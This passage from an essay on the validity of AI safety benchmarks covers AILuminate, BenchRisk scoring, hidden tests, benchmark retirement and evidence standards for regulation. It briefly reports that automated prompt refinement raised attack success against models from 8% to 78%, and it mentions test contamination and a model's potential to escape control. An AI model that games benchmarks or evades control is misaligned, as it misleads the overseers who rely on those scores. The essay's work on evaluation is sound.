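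Ghosh and colleagues caution that no evaluation can guarantee safety. The test consists of single exchanges, so it does not cover dangers that develop over a long conversation. A related study by the company PRISM Eval found that a program could raise the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. An "Excellent" grade on fixed prompts is therefore weak evidence that a system would withstand a determined attacker. According to its own checklist, MLCommons did not adopt one possible safeguard, a prominent statement that the prompts cover only a small part of what users might ask.

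In his study for the Joint Research Centre, Joaquin Vanschoren recommended using safety benchmarks to help classify models under the AI Act. He is also one of the three chairs listed on the AILuminate paper, so he has a stake in the recommendation, though it may be right.

### BenchRisk: a benchmark for benchmarks

The problems with v0.5 also inspired an attempt to score benchmarks themselves. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, studied 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision. They matched these with 196 countermeasures. The result, BenchRisk, scores a benchmark from 0 to 100 on each of five qualities:

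- **Longevity:** whether the score stays meaningful over time
- **Correctness:** whether something biases it
- **Comprehensiveness:** whether the questions cover what users think they cover
- **Consistency:** whether chance affects the score too much
- **Intelligibility:** whether users can understand the result

Each possible failure has a severity between 0 and 1, which the researchers estimated by expert judgement. Its likelihood starts at 1, on the pessimistic assumption that it will happen. Each countermeasure reduces the severity, the likelihood or both, and the benchmark earns points for the risk removed:

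points = original severity − (remaining severity × remaining likelihood)

One failure on the list is that developers can run a test as often as they like, and so adjust their models until the score improves. Its severity is 0.8. AILuminate restricts testing on demand, which the researchers judged to cut the likelihood by 70%, from 1 to 0.3. It earns

0.8 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.56

or about 0.6 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns nothing. If AILuminate added another measure that halved the remaining likelihood to 0.15, its points would rise to 0.68. Adding up the points for every failure under a quality, and rescaling them, gives the score out of 100.

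| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| MLCommons v0.5 | 21 | 34 | 48 | 36 | 66 | 41 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 | 40 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 | 38 |

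Longevity is the most common weakness. Apart from AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, no benchmark scored above 28 for longevity. McGregor and colleagues attribute this to academic habits more than carelessness. Researchers publish their questions so that others can check the work, but this also makes the test easier for models to learn. A low score is therefore a reason to be wary of using a benchmark for decisions, though it is no criticism of one intended only for research.

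BenchRisk has conflicts of interest. Some of its authors also worked on AILuminate, which ranked first, and they built the first list of failures from MLCommons' experience. They acknowledge that this could favour the benchmarks they examined early. Their judgements also vary. When five of them scored BBQ separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 countermeasures, or 60%. They plan to accept benchmark makers' statements about their own practices without requiring proof.

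A BenchRisk score measures how well a benchmark's makers guarded against known faults. A high score also does not show whether the benchmark's results support a particular decision, which was Messick's question. A hospital cannot learn from AILuminate's BenchRisk score of 74 whether an Excellent grade predicts safe medical advice.

### Hidden questions, expiry dates and stated purposes

Keeping questions private mainly prevents contamination. It would have helped SWE-bench Verified, but it also makes faulty tests harder to find. OpenAI and others found the bad tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because the tasks were available to read.

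Hidden tests also become less reliable when developers can submit to them many times. Even a developer that sees only its total score can submit many versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest, which may just be lucky. Suppose a hidden test has 100 questions, and a developer submits 100 equally good versions, each with an even chance of getting any question right. A typical version will score 50%, give or take 5 points, but the best will score about 62% by luck alone. ARC-AGI's private test was used for roughly 10,000 evaluations over four years of competitions, and its makers suspect that competitors' systems had become fitted to it. Limiting the number of attempts is therefore as important as keeping the questions secret.

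Expiry dates address tests that were once sound but may no longer be. Only one of the five developers Li and colleagues interviewed sets them. He assumes models will learn a prompt as soon as he shares it, so he estimates how long each dataset will last and treats replacing it as a regular cost. An expiry date lets developers retire a test without first proving a leak, but because the date is a guess, they may retire a good test or keep a bad one.

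*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes retiring a benchmark when evidence of a fault appears, such as saturation, contamination or too many wrong answers in the key. One study it cites found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions examined. Under the proposal, benchmark makers or public bodies would assess the fault, publish a report explaining how to interpret past scores, and notify users. In the EU, the AI Office could keep a list of retired safety benchmarks, and companies would have to update their model cards by a deadline.

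San Joaquin and colleagues' proposal for retiring benchmarks would help when a benchmark's makers have moved on or have no incentive to act. They used SWE-bench in a partly fictional example of a retirement report about seven months before OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. Their proposal sets no numerical limits, so officials would still have to decide how much contamination is too much. For that reason, they recommend an appeals process and independent experts.

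A statement of intended use addresses misinterpretation, which neither secrecy nor an expiry date can prevent. Even if MASK had been entirely private and brand new, its score would not have shown how likely a model was to escape control. A statement takes almost no effort to write, but companies can ignore it. OpenAI wrote that SWE-bench Verified needed other tests alongside it, yet Anthropic came to use part of it as the only test for one of its thresholds. Even so, the warning gave outsiders a clear standard for judging that decision. Such statements would work better if benchmark makers named the decisions they rule out, as MLCommons did, and if companies had to explain in the model card why they had used a benchmark beyond its stated purpose.

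### When demands for evidence delay action

All these remedies raise the standard that a benchmark must meet, but Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that officials who hold regulation to too high a standard of evidence will neglect risks that are hard to study. They point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote the experiment that showed how far safety scores depend on the scorer, so this objection does not rest on a belief that benchmarks are reliable.

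The argument is strong when the decision is to add protection. Suppose a precaution costs *C*, a failure without it would cost *H*, and the precaution would prevent the failure. If the probability of failure is *p*, the precaution is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

If the failure would do 100 times as much harm as the precaution, a probability of failure just over 1% is enough to justify the precaution. Evidence well short of proof can establish that probability. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out a danger.

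By the same inequality, a company that wants to release a model without the precaution has a much harder task. It needs good evidence that the probability is below 1%, and a passing score on a loosely related test does not provide it. Requiring validity evidence from the company does not delay protection, but if a regulator had to produce it before any safeguard could apply, protection might take years, since many of the most serious risks have no validated benchmark.

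Precautions can still be mistaken. A poor test could keep a useful medical model from patients or burden a small developer with duties meant for dangerous systems, and *C* has to include those losses. Casper and colleagues argue that early regulation should therefore focus on producing evidence. A government can require developers to disclose test versions, system prompts and known contamination before anyone agrees on which scores predict harm, and researchers need those records to learn which ones do.
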